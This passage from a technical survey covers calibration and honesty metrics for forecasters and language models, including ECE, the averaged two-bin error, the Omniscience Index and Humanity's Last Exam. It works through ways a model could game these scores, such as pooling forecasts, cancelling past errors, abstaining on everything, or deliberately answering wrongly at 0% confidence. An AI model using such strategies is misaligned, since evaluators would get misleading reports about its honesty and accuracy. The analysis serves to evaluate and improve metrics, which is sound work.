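| Smooth calibration error | yes | yes | no |
| Distance to calibration | yes | yes | no |
| Brier score | no | yes | yes |

ECE with fixed bins is unsound because errors can cancel within every bin, as in an example Kumar and colleagues constructed. Hartline and colleagues suggest letting the number of bins grow as the cube root of the sample size, which means 10 bins for 1,000 answers.

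These labels depend on how they are defined. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced truthfulness as a requirement, lists ECE as complete, but its definition of completeness covers only forecasters who repeat one correct probability or predict every outcome perfectly. Its definition of soundness is similarly weak. Hartline and colleagues describe a score that satisfies it. The score adds the squared difference between the average forecast and the overall frequency to the share of events that the forecaster got wrong with full certainty. Someone who says 0.8 whenever the chance is 0.2, and 0.2 whenever it is 0.8, would do very well on that score if the two kinds of event were equally common.

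### One population worked through

The example with chances between 1/3 and 2/3 used ECE without bins, but the same problem remains when every group is large. Suppose each person is equally likely to have a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance of developing an illness, and a test samples 100 people. One forecaster reports each person's true chance, and another says 0.5 for everyone. Both are perfectly calibrated.

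The truthful forecaster's reports form two groups of about 50. The number of illnesses in a group of 50 has a variance of 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 and a standard deviation of 2.83. On average, this number differs from its expected value by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 2.26 people. The differences for the two groups add up to about 4.5 people out of 100, which gives an expected ECE of 0.045.

The constant forecaster puts all 100 people in one group. To this forecaster, each person is a coin toss, so the count has a variance of 25 and differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The expected ECE is therefore 0.040, and the forecaster who can't tell the two kinds of people apart gets the better score.

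The constant forecaster benefits when errors in the two groups cancel. Suppose the sample has 50 people of each kind, and 13 of the low-risk people fall ill instead of the expected 10, but only 38 of the high-risk people do instead of the expected 40. The truthful forecaster's ECE is (3 + 2) / 100 = 0.05. The constant forecaster's ECE is only 0.01, because it pools everyone into one group, where 51 people fall ill against a forecast of 50.

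Cancellation doesn't always outweigh the value of information. If the chances were 0.1 and 0.9, the truthful forecaster's expected ECE would be about 0.034, better than the constant's 0.040. In this setup, the constant 0.5 scores better only if the chances are less extreme than about 0.15 and 0.85.

Using more bins raises the truthful forecaster's expected error. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider an ECE with m bins and N predictions, where the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The truthful forecaster's expected error is of order √(m/N), while a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error of order √(1/N), because all the predictions fall in one bin. With the 15 bins that Kumar and colleagues used, the first error is nearly four times the second, up to constant factors.

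Hartline and colleagues prove a general version. Replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average forecast cannot increase the error, whether it is measured by ECE, binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the distance to calibration. This holds for every possible set of outcomes, not just on average. For ECE, it follows because the absolute value of a sum, such as |−3 + 2|, is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, |−3| + |2|.

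The constant in the theorem is the average forecast for the test sample, so it varies slightly between samples. For example, a sample with 47 low-risk and 53 high-risk people has an average chance of 0.518. Someone who saw the whole sample in advance and reported its average for everyone would have an expected ECE of 0.032, even lower than the 0.040 from always saying 0.5.

### The averaged two-bin error

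To fix this, Hartline and colleagues designed the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). Choose a boundary q between 0 and 1 and put forecasts below q in one bin and the rest in the other. Add up the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, square the two sums, add the squares and divide by N². ATB is the average of the result over all values of q:

ATB = average over q of (1/N²) × [ (Σ over pᵢ < q of (pᵢ − yᵢ))² + (Σ over pᵢ ≥ q of (pᵢ − yᵢ))² ]

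For example, the model from the earlier sections gave 100 answers, 50 at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9. On the answers at 0.6, the forecasts and the outcomes both add up to 30, so the difference is 0. On the answers at 0.9, the forecasts add up to 45 and the outcomes to 40, so the difference is 5. Wherever the boundary falls, the squared differences on its two sides add up to 25, so ATB is 25 / 10,000 = 0.0025. Its square root, 0.05, happens to equal the model's ECE.

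The proof that ATB is truthful rests on a fact about variances. Let cᵢ be the true chance of event i. In any bin, the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ has an expected value of Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ), and if the outcomes are independent its variance is Σcᵢ(1 − cᵢ). The expected square of a quantity is the square of its expected value plus its variance. Variances of independent events simply add, so the total over both bins is the same wherever the boundary falls:

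expected ATB = ATB computed with cᵢ in place of yᵢ + (1/N²) Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecasts. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when every forecast equals the true chance. Forecasting the true chances therefore gives the lowest possible expected ATB.

Squaring alone would not be enough. Murphy's reliability term also squares the gaps, but it divides each bin's squared sum by the size of the bin, and the chance variation it picks up then grows with the number of bins. Here are the expected scores in the population with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, for samples of 100:

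| Forecast | ECE | Smooth calibration error | Murphy's reliability | Brier score | ATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's true chance | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.0032 | 0.160 | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.250 | 0.0025 |
| The sample's average chance, for everyone | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.0016 | 0.249 | 0.0016 |

ATB ranks the truthful forecaster (0.0016) above the one who always says 0.5 (0.0025). The reliability term reverses that ranking. Ferro and Fricker's correction would bring both expected reliability terms to zero, leaving the two forecasters tied. The smooth calibration error ranks this pair correctly but still gives its best score to forecasting the sample average.

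The bottom row shows a limit of ATB's truthfulness. A forecaster who knows the sample's average chance can report it for everyone and get the same expected ATB as a truthful forecaster, even though this reveals nothing about any individual. In a two-person example from Hartline and colleagues, the true chances are 0.25 and 0.75, and reporting 0.5 for both gives an expected ATB of 0.094, the same as reporting the truth. They prove that truth is the only best report when the people are a random sample and the forecaster must fix a rule for turning a person's features into a forecast before seeing who is in the sample. Most tests of a trained model meet these conditions, but the result doesn't cover a developer who adjusts confidences after looking at the test set.

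Truthfulness also concerns only the average score, so a truthful measure can still rank forecasters wrongly in a single test. In the example population, a normal approximation gives always saying 0.5 a better score than the truth in about 57% of tests on ECE and about 46% on ATB. A larger test doesn't help, because the expected difference in ATB and its random scatter both shrink in proportion to 1/N. With the same 100 people, the Brier score would rank the two forecasters correctly in well over 99% of tests. ATB is therefore poor at identifying which of two calibrated forecasters knows more, and its advantage over ECE is that it doesn't systematically favor the one who knows less.

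ATB detects miscalibration about as well as any measure can. A single bin would show only whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Averaging over every boundary between two bins also catches errors that cancel overall, because some boundaries will separate the forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. Hartline and colleagues prove that ATB is at least 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error and at most six times that error, so the two approach zero together. With N samples, ATB can distinguish a calibrated forecaster from one whose smooth calibration error exceeds a constant times 1/√N, and no measure can improve on that rate.

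As with ECE, an ATB value means little without the value expected from a calibrated model. If the 100-answer model were calibrated, its expected ATB would be (50 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 10,000 = 0.00165, so its actual ATB of 0.0025 is weak evidence of miscalibration.

Researchers who prefer ordinary bins can make the measure truthful by squaring the gaps and giving every bin the same number of answers. Dividing by bin size then makes no difference, because all the sizes are equal, and the variance argument still holds.

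### Forecasters who can cancel past errors

The argument for ATB assumes that the forecaster commits to every forecast before learning any outcome. This is usually true for a benchmark with a fixed list of questions, but not for a system that predicts news events over several months and learns how its early forecasts turned out while still making new ones. Haghtalab and colleagues studied this sequential case and found that it gives forecasters a new way to lower their error.

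Their example repeats a block of three events. The first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. The forecaster knows all this. A truthful forecaster predicts 1/2, 0 and 1, while a strategic one adjusts its predictions to the flip's result.

| Outcomes in the block | Truthful forecasts | Strategic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

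The strategic forecaster says 1/2 twice in every block, once for an event that happens and once for an event that doesn't. Exactly half of the events it forecasts at 1/2 therefore occur, and its calibration error is zero. The truthful forecaster's error depends on how the coin lands. After 100 blocks, the number of heads will differ from 50 by about 4 on average, which gives an expected ECE of about 0.013 over the 300 events.

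The strategic forecaster achieves this by predicting 50% for 100 events whose outcomes it already knows. Its Brier score is 0.167, which is worse than the truthful forecaster's 0.083.

Haghtalab and colleagues found the same weakness in the smooth calibration error, the distance to calibration and several other measures, including one based on decision-makers' losses. For the smooth calibration error, it appears with any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. A truthful forecaster's total error over T events grows at least as fast as √T, while a strategic forecaster can limit theirs to a power of log T.

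They address this by averaging the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the events. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it gains little from cancelling them. They prove that truthful forecasts come within a constant factor of the best achievable expected score under this measure.

A constant factor still leaves some room for strategy, but Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even if the events are independent. Their simplest illustration assumes a measure that ignores the order of events. In it, ten fair coin flips are followed by ten events that are certain to happen. If all ten flips come up 0, which happens once in 1,024 times, a truthful forecaster has forecast 1/2 for ten events that didn't happen and 1 for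 ten that did. Someone who keeps saying 1/2 has twenty forecasts of 1/2, and exactly half of those events happened. With long enough sequences, any complete and sound measure has to give the second forecaster the lower error. A forecaster who tells the truth except after this rare run of flips will therefore have a lower expected error than one who always tells the truth.

The full proof drops the assumption about order. It starts from a calibrated record in which every forecast is 1/2 and changes it, one position at a time, into a miscalibrated record in which the forecaster says 1 when the event happens and 1/2 when it doesn't. A complete and sound measure must give the final record a higher expected error than the first, so at least one of the changes must raise the expected error. At that position, after some history, a forecaster who knows the next event will happen gets a lower expected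 error by saying 1/2 than by saying 1.

The impossibility matters more in theory than in practice. The gain that the proof guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of events, because the forecaster must wait for an extremely rare history. Gokul and colleagues also build a nearly truthful measure by taking the smooth calibration error, subtracting an allowance for sampling error (with a floor of zero), and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. Under this measure, the ratio of the truthful forecaster's expected score to the best achievable one approaches 1 almost exponentially fast.

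### What truthfulness does not guarantee

Truthfulness determines which forecast ranks first but constrains the order of the others much less. Lu and colleagues prove two results for batch tests. Perfect recalibration never raises a forecaster's expected error on a truthful measure. And if two forecasters are both calibrated, and blurring the first one's forecasts could reproduce the second one's, then the first one's expected error is no higher than the second one's.

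Neither result covers a comparison between miscalibrated forecasters. In the population with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, suppose someone can tell the two kinds of people apart but exaggerates, saying 0.1 and 0.9. The expected ATB for 100 people is about 0.0057, more than twice the 0.0025 from saying 0.5 for everyone. The exaggerated forecasts are indeed less calibrated, but most users would still prefer them. Their expected Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.25 for saying 0.5 for everyone. Lu and colleagues extend their ranking result to nearly calibrated forecasters, provided that the remaining miscalibration is smaller than the difference in how informative the forecasters are. They warn that language models may not meet this condition, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can leave their confidences poorly calibrated.

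Their own experiments used image classifiers. They saved many versions of a small network during 40 training runs and recalibrated each version by dividing its raw scores by a constant fitted on separate images. Then they checked how different calibration errors ranked the versions on 5,000 test images. With 2,000 bins, versions with a lower ECE were nearly always more accurate (the rank correlation between ECE and the error rate was 0.97). With 5 bins, the correlation was −0.28, so versions with a lower ECE tended to be less accurate. A truthful calibration error that checks the probability of every label, not just the top one, had correlations of 0.99 with 2,000 bins and 0.88 with 5.

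Lu and colleagues take this stability as support for truthful measures, and it does show that the choice of bins matters less for them. But a calibration score that correlates so strongly with the error rate is largely measuring how good the predictions are, which raises a question about its discriminant validity. The theory explains the correlation, since for a calibrated forecaster the expected ATB is exactly the expected Brier score divided by N, and the label-by-label error has a similar identity. Once recalibration has removed most of the miscalibration, the remaining differences in a truthful error mostly reflect how informative the predictions are.

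The proofs for ATB assume fixed events, but a language model that switches to a different answer also changes the event its confidence refers to. Lu and colleagues show that a measure that is truthful for fixed events can stop being truthful in this case. Suppose each of N questions has four options with true chances of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. A model that picks the best option and reports 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / N = 0.25/N. A model that picks an option with a chance of 0.25 and reports 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.1875/N. The second model is equally well calibrated and less accurate, but it scores better because its outcomes vary less.

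They repair the measure by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by N. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right and the model reports q, each question now contributes 1 − q² instead of q(1 − q), so the score is always lowest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. In the example, the scores become 0.75/N and 0.94/N. The added term is at most 1/N, so it barely changes the scores of miscalibrated models on large tests.

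Stated percentages leave even more room for this. In Lu and colleagues' setup, confidence is the largest probability that a model assigns to any option, so with four options it can't fall below 0.25. A chatbot that states its confidence has no such floor. If it deliberately chose a wrong option on every question and stated 0% confidence, its ECE, its ATB and even its Brier score would all be zero, the best possible score, although its accuracy would also be zero.

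## Scoring simple strategies on indices that count abstentions

With a metric's formula, you can work out by hand how it scores strategies that require no self-knowledge, such as always answering, always abstaining, or always stating the same confidence.

This check is most useful for indices created for a particular paper or leaderboard, since few of them have proofs and each designer has to decide how to score "I don't know". If an empty strategy scores well, a good score alone is not evidence of honesty or calibration. Even a bad score for the empty strategy is useful as a baseline for comparing other scores.

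### The honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty*

Yang and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether training had taught a model to decline the questions it can't answer without also declining the ones it can. They compare the model's responses before and after training. Over-conservativeness is the share of the questions it used to answer correctly that it now refuses. Prudence is the share of refusals among the questions it didn't answer correctly before and still doesn't. Then

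honesty score = ½ × [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

A model that refuses everything has a prudence and an over-conservativeness of 1, and a model that never refuses has 0 for both, so each scores 0.5. Refusing at random at any rate also gives 0.5 on average, because both components then equal that rate. The index therefore passes the check. As with AUROC, 0.5 is the baseline, and a model can beat it only by refusing unknown questions more often than known ones. But 0.5 doesn't mean "half honest", and the score alone doesn't distinguish a model that never refuses from one that always does. Readers need the two components to see that difference, and Yang and colleagues report them.

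A model would score much better, a perfect 1.0, if training made it answer wrongly every question it used to get right and refuse all the others. The wrong answers wouldn't raise its over-conservativeness because they aren't refusals. Yang and colleagues also report accuracy, which would immediately reveal the failure.

The score also doesn't depend on how much the model knew to begin with. Suppose one model knew the answers to 90 of 100 questions and another knew 10, and each now refuses a tenth of the questions it knew and half of those it didn't. Both score 0.7, although the first gives wrong answers to 5 of the questions it didn't know and the second to 45. That is defensible in a measure meant to separate honesty from knowledge, but a user would notice the difference in wrong answers.

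Later work uses "honesty" for other formulas. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines honesty as having a confidence on each question that equals the model's chance of answering it correctly. A model that reports the same confidence on every question meets this standard only if all the questions are equally hard for it.

*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) multiplies the share of truthful responses by the share of informative ones. Always abstaining scores 0 because refusals are not informative. But the product doesn't measure how many responses are both truthful and informative. A model that refuses half the questions and confidently answers the other half wrongly scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, without giving a useful response, because its refusals count as truthful and its wrong answers count as informative.

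Helmholtz HZI's *Score Calculation* describes a test with 200 invented species names, in which a refusal earns three points, more than a partial answer. Refusing is the right response to every question, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks. The scoring suits the test, but only questions about real species could show whether a model can tell real names from invented ones. The MASK benchmark has a similar weakness, since a model that evades every question never lies.

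### The Omniscience Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, runs a benchmark of hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define its main score as

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i of incorrect ones, p of partially correct ones (such as "25" when the answer is 24.8) and a of abstentions. A correct answer earns a point, an incorrect one loses a point, and the other two count zero. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from answering, so answering pays when q is above 50%.

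Under this rule, a model with 60 right and 40 wrong answers out of 100 scores 20, and so does a model with 20 right answers and 80 abstentions. Someone who can easily check answers would want the first model, because it gives three times as many correct ones. Someone who has to act on the answers unchecked might well want the second, because it gives no wrong ones.

The table applies the check to a model that gives no partial answers and would get 30 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The companion hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly.

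| Strategy | Accuracy | Omniscience Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 30% | −40 | 100% |
| Refuses half the questions at random | 15% | −20 | 41% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Refusing at random halves the loss without showing any self-knowledge. Any model that is wrong more often than right can raise its index this way, and at launch that described nearly every model, since only three of the 36 scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, but they say the case is rare in practice because the lowest attempt rate they saw was 42% and the next lowest was 65%.

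The hallucination rate is a worse measure on its own. It is 100% for any model that answers everything and gives no partial answers, even one with 99 right and 1 wrong, and 0% for a model that never answers. Jackson and colleagues publish it with accuracy and the index, though, and a reader can work out any one of the three from the other two. GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%, which gives about −6. The index ranks Haiku above GPT-5, although Haiku got fewer than half as many questions right, and it ranks a model that never answers above both.

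Models that abstain on most questions appeared soon afterwards. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that one of them, the very small MiniCPM5-1B, scored −1, the best in its size class. The company wrote that the model had earned this score "by abstaining rather than hallucinating" and called it "an honest posture". In September, the leaderboard page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, listed the same model with the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. The larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its index was −12, which is 12 points lower than if it had abstained on every question.

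The index can't show whether such refusals reflect self-knowledge. To test that, one could ask the model the refused questions again without letting it abstain. If its accuracy on them matched its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer, its refusals were no better than random.

Artificial Analysis (2025) argued at the index's launch that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the companies that train them, for attempting every question. The company limits this argument to factual recall and accepts that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in other tasks, such as coding. On that reading, the index measures how reliable a model is as a source of facts, and a model that never answers is better in that role than one that is usually wrong. The index is a weaker measure of how well a model distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

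The benchmark moved to version 1.1 in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the index the Net Score but keeps its scale and treatment of refusals. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, now scores 54, so a model that always abstained would no longer rank near the top.

The company's overall ranking doesn't use the Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Always abstaining therefore earns 5 of the 15 available points, as much as answering everything and being right half the time. Of the two models that tied with a Net Score of 20, the one with 60 right and 40 wrong answers gets 6 points, and the one with 20 right answers and 80 abstentions gets 7.

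With this combination, the confidence above which answering raises a model's expected score depends on its other results. If a model has 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, attempting one more question gains it about 0.036 points if it is right and loses 0.125 if it is wrong, so it should answer only when it is more than about 78% confident. For a model with 10 right answers, 70 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, the threshold is about 50%. The more questions a model answers correctly, the fewer are left in the denominator of its hallucination rate, and the more each new error lowers its score.

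### The calibration error of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, most of them written by academics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues ask each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report accuracy and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of Murphy's reliability term, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

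OpenAI's o1 got 8.0% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 83. If it had given the same answers but stated 8% confidence every time, all the answers would have fallen into one bin where confidence matched accuracy, and the error would have been 0. Software that splits tied answers into groups of 100 would have reported about 3, because accuracy varies by chance between groups. Stating 0% every time would have given an error of only 8. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error of the eight models in the original results, at 73, so o1 would have scored better than all of them with either fixed confidence.

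Kalai and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would also get zero calibration error on HLE if it always answered incorrectly with 0% confidence.

In defence of the measure, Phan and colleagues reasonably argue that on questions this hard, models should recognise their uncertainty instead of confidently giving wrong answers. A model that gives 8% confidence on every question has done that, and its user has fair warning. An error of 83 at 8% accuracy implies that the model typically stated about 90% confidence. A high error on HLE is therefore more informative than a low one, which could come from giving a single well-chosen number for every question. AUROC would reveal this, but accuracy, which is reported alongside the error, doesn't.

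Even the high errors are hard to interpret, because Phan and colleagues sent questions to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 100, it would be 90% confident and always wrong. HLE's filter was less direct, since it relied on several models and let some answerable questions through, but part of the measured overconfidence may still come from the selection.

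Faulty answer keys add further error. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised edition, reports that flawed questions bias both the accuracy and the calibration figures. A newer set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Artificial Analysis scores it only on whether the model's first answer is correct, so stated confidence has no effect and abstaining gets no credit.

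### Stating the penalty in the question

Most benchmarks treat abstention the way HLE-Diamond does in that ranking. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including HLE, mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so always answering is the best strategy for any model.

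They propose to put the scoring rule into the question itself. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right then expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) Some exams for people already work this way, among them India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

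The Omniscience Index applies the first of these penalties without stating it to the models. Its instructions tell them to answer only if confident and say that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, but "confident" could mean 51% or 90%. The next table shows why this matters by changing only how readily one calibrated model abstains. The model assigns 90% confidence to 40 answers, 60% to 30 and 20% to 30.

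| When the model answers | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Above 50% confidence | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| Above 75% confidence | 36 | 32 | 24 |

The knowledge and self-knowledge are the same in every row, but each row scores highest in one column. A leaderboard with an unannounced penalty therefore ranks models partly by how closely their default caution matches the designer's choice. If the question states the penalty, a model can pick the best row for that penalty, so one model can be best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues grant that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies too much between users and tasks to fix in advance. They argue that a stated threshold allows fair grading even if it was chosen arbitrarily. They also want such thresholds in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test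 does little if all the others reward guessing.

Always abstaining still scores 0 at every threshold, and when the penalty is 9, it beats answering every question with 85% accuracy, which scores −50. But a tester can now ask the same questions at several thresholds, and a model that answers or refuses out of fixed habit, whatever the threshold, will score badly at some of them.

Models don't necessarily adapt to a confidence target stated in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tried to train models to do this, but the models didn't behave distinctly at different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a new training method for the same purpose. Even if a model adapts perfectly, that shows only how it behaves when someone states a target. Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't state one, so what matters for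 them is its default caution, which the unannounced penalty does test.

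## Simulations in which the true calibration error is known

A real model's true calibration error is never known, so calculating its ECE can't show whether ECE is accurate. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true error by choosing a distribution for the model's confidences and a true calibration curve, which gives the actual chance of being correct at each confidence. The computer then draws a test of, say, 300 answers, marks each one right or wrong at random with the chance given by the curve, and calculates the ECE. After a thousand tests, the average ECE minus the true error is the bias, and the variation in ECE between tests is the random error.

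A researcher with a single real test can estimate the random error by resampling the answers, but resampling doesn't reveal the bias. Roelofs and colleagues give this as their reason for simulating.

### Noise and cancellation

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 300 answers, which fall into 15 bins of 20, and its true accuracy is near 0.7 in every bin. The observed accuracy in a bin of 20 has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.10, and differs from the true accuracy by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. ECE averages the absolute differences, so its expected value is about 0.08 even though the true calibration error is zero. With 200 answers per bin, the expected ECE is about 0.026.

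This model's ECE on 300 answers has a standard deviation of only about 0.016 between tests. A result of 0.08 is all noise here, but with an error bar of 0.016 it looks like firm evidence of miscalibration.

The next table extends the example to models that are overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE, 20 answers per bin | Expected ECE, 200 answers per bin |
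|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |

The bias is largest for the best-calibrated models, because when the true gap is zero, chance can only make the observed gap larger, while at a true gap of 0.20 it makes the observed gap larger in some bins and smaller in others, and the effects average out. On 300 answers, a perfectly calibrated model and one that is off by 0.05 therefore get almost the same expected ECE. Subtracting 0.08 from every result wouldn't correct this, because a model with a true error of 0.10 would then score about 0.04.

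Binning can also hide error. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7 and 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, with equal numbers of answers at each. With a bin for each confidence, the ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. A larger test would give the same result.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that binning can only lower the measured error and sampling noise can only raise its expected value, so ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true error. If the calibration curve is smooth, their bound on the error hidden by binning shrinks in proportion to 1/B for B bins, while their bound on the noise grows as √(B/N) for N answers. Making B proportional to the cube root of N, as Hartline and colleagues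 also suggest, gives the best balance for both equal-width and equal-mass bins. Even then, halving the bound on the total error takes eight times as many answers.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect of sample size on real data. It drew random subsets from 771 questions about gender and pronouns and calculated the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each. The average fell from 0.263 with 50 questions to 0.240 with 500. The bias was modest because the model was so badly calibrated. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but the second figure is too low because any two subsets of 500 share most of their questions. Independent tests of that size would have a standard deviation of about 0.013.

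### Simulations based on real image classifiers

Real confidences are seldom spread evenly, so in 2020 Roelofs and colleagues based their simulations on the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three sets of photographs. For each classifier, they fitted a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) to the confidences and a simple curve to the rise in accuracy with confidence. Each pair of curves defined an artificial model with a known true calibration error, from which they drew 1,000 tests at each sample size. They used the root-mean-square version of the calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

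With 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, a measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model could still appear to be off by 2%. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

Equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of answers, had a consistently smaller bias than equal-width bins. The classifiers gave most of their answers a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and a handful of answers in the others. As with Murphy's reliability term, each occupied bin, however few answers it holds, adds about c(1 − c)/N to the squared error by chance, where c is the bin's true accuracy. This amount is 0.25/N at an accuracy of 0.5 but only about 0.01/N at 0.99. Equal-mass bins mostly cover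 confidences near 1, where chance adds the least error.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins, called the monotonic sweep. Starting from one, it increases the number of equal-mass bins one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next. It then uses the previous number. Like isotonic regression, the rule assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence, so a fall is a sign that the bins have become small enough for noise to dominate.

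Across the ten artificial models, the sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator, which applies Ferro and Fricker's correction. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, because the sweep used too many bins when four or fewer would have been best. Both methods still need many answers. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be reliably detected.

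The simulation favors the sweep, however, because every fitted accuracy curve rises with confidence, as the sweep's rule assumes. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time when it states 70% confidence and 60% of the time when it states 90%, and it states each equally often. Its true error is the average of 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2. Because accuracy falls from the first group to the second, the sweep goes back to a single bin, where the average confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.7. The sweep therefore gives an error of 0.1, half the true value, even on a very large test.

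*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements of language models, citing its lower bias. The evidence for that lower bias comes from image classifiers, so anyone applying the rule to a chatbot should first check that accuracy rises with confidence.

### Removing the upward bias

ECE overestimates small errors because it uses the same answers to find a gap and to measure it. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, separate the two steps. They split the test into five parts and use four of them to fit a recalibration function. On the fifth part, they use only the direction of the correction:

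- if the function corrects a confidence upwards, the answer contributes outcome − confidence;
- if it corrects the confidence downwards, the answer contributes confidence − outcome.

They repeat this for each of the five parts and average all the contributions. The result is V-ECE.

In the 100-answer example, a good recalibration function would lower the confidences of 0.9. The 40 correct answers in that group would then contribute −0.1 each and the 10 wrong ones 0.9 each, for a total of 5. The group at 0.6 contributes 0 in either direction, so the estimate is 5/100 = 0.05. If the direction is right, the expected contribution is the true gap, and if it is wrong, it is minus the true gap. The average estimate therefore can't exceed the true error. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected V-ECE of zero, compared with an expected ECE of 0.08 in the example with 15 bins of 20. (Berta and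 colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which brings back a little upward bias.)

No estimator of the average absolute gap between stated confidence and accuracy can be unbiased. Suppose a model always states 0.5 and its true accuracy is θ, so its true error is |θ − 0.5|. The expected value of any estimate from n answers is a polynomial in θ. Polynomials are smooth and |θ − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so the two can't be equal for every θ. The squared error (θ − 0.5)² is a polynomial, which is why a correction like Ferro and Fricker's can work for squared gaps.

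*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a simple estimator for squared gaps that needs no bins. The estimator sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's residual (outcome minus confidence) by the next answer's residual, and averages the products. This works because neighboring answers have nearly the same confidence, and so nearly the same true gap, while their chance variations are independent and cancel on average.

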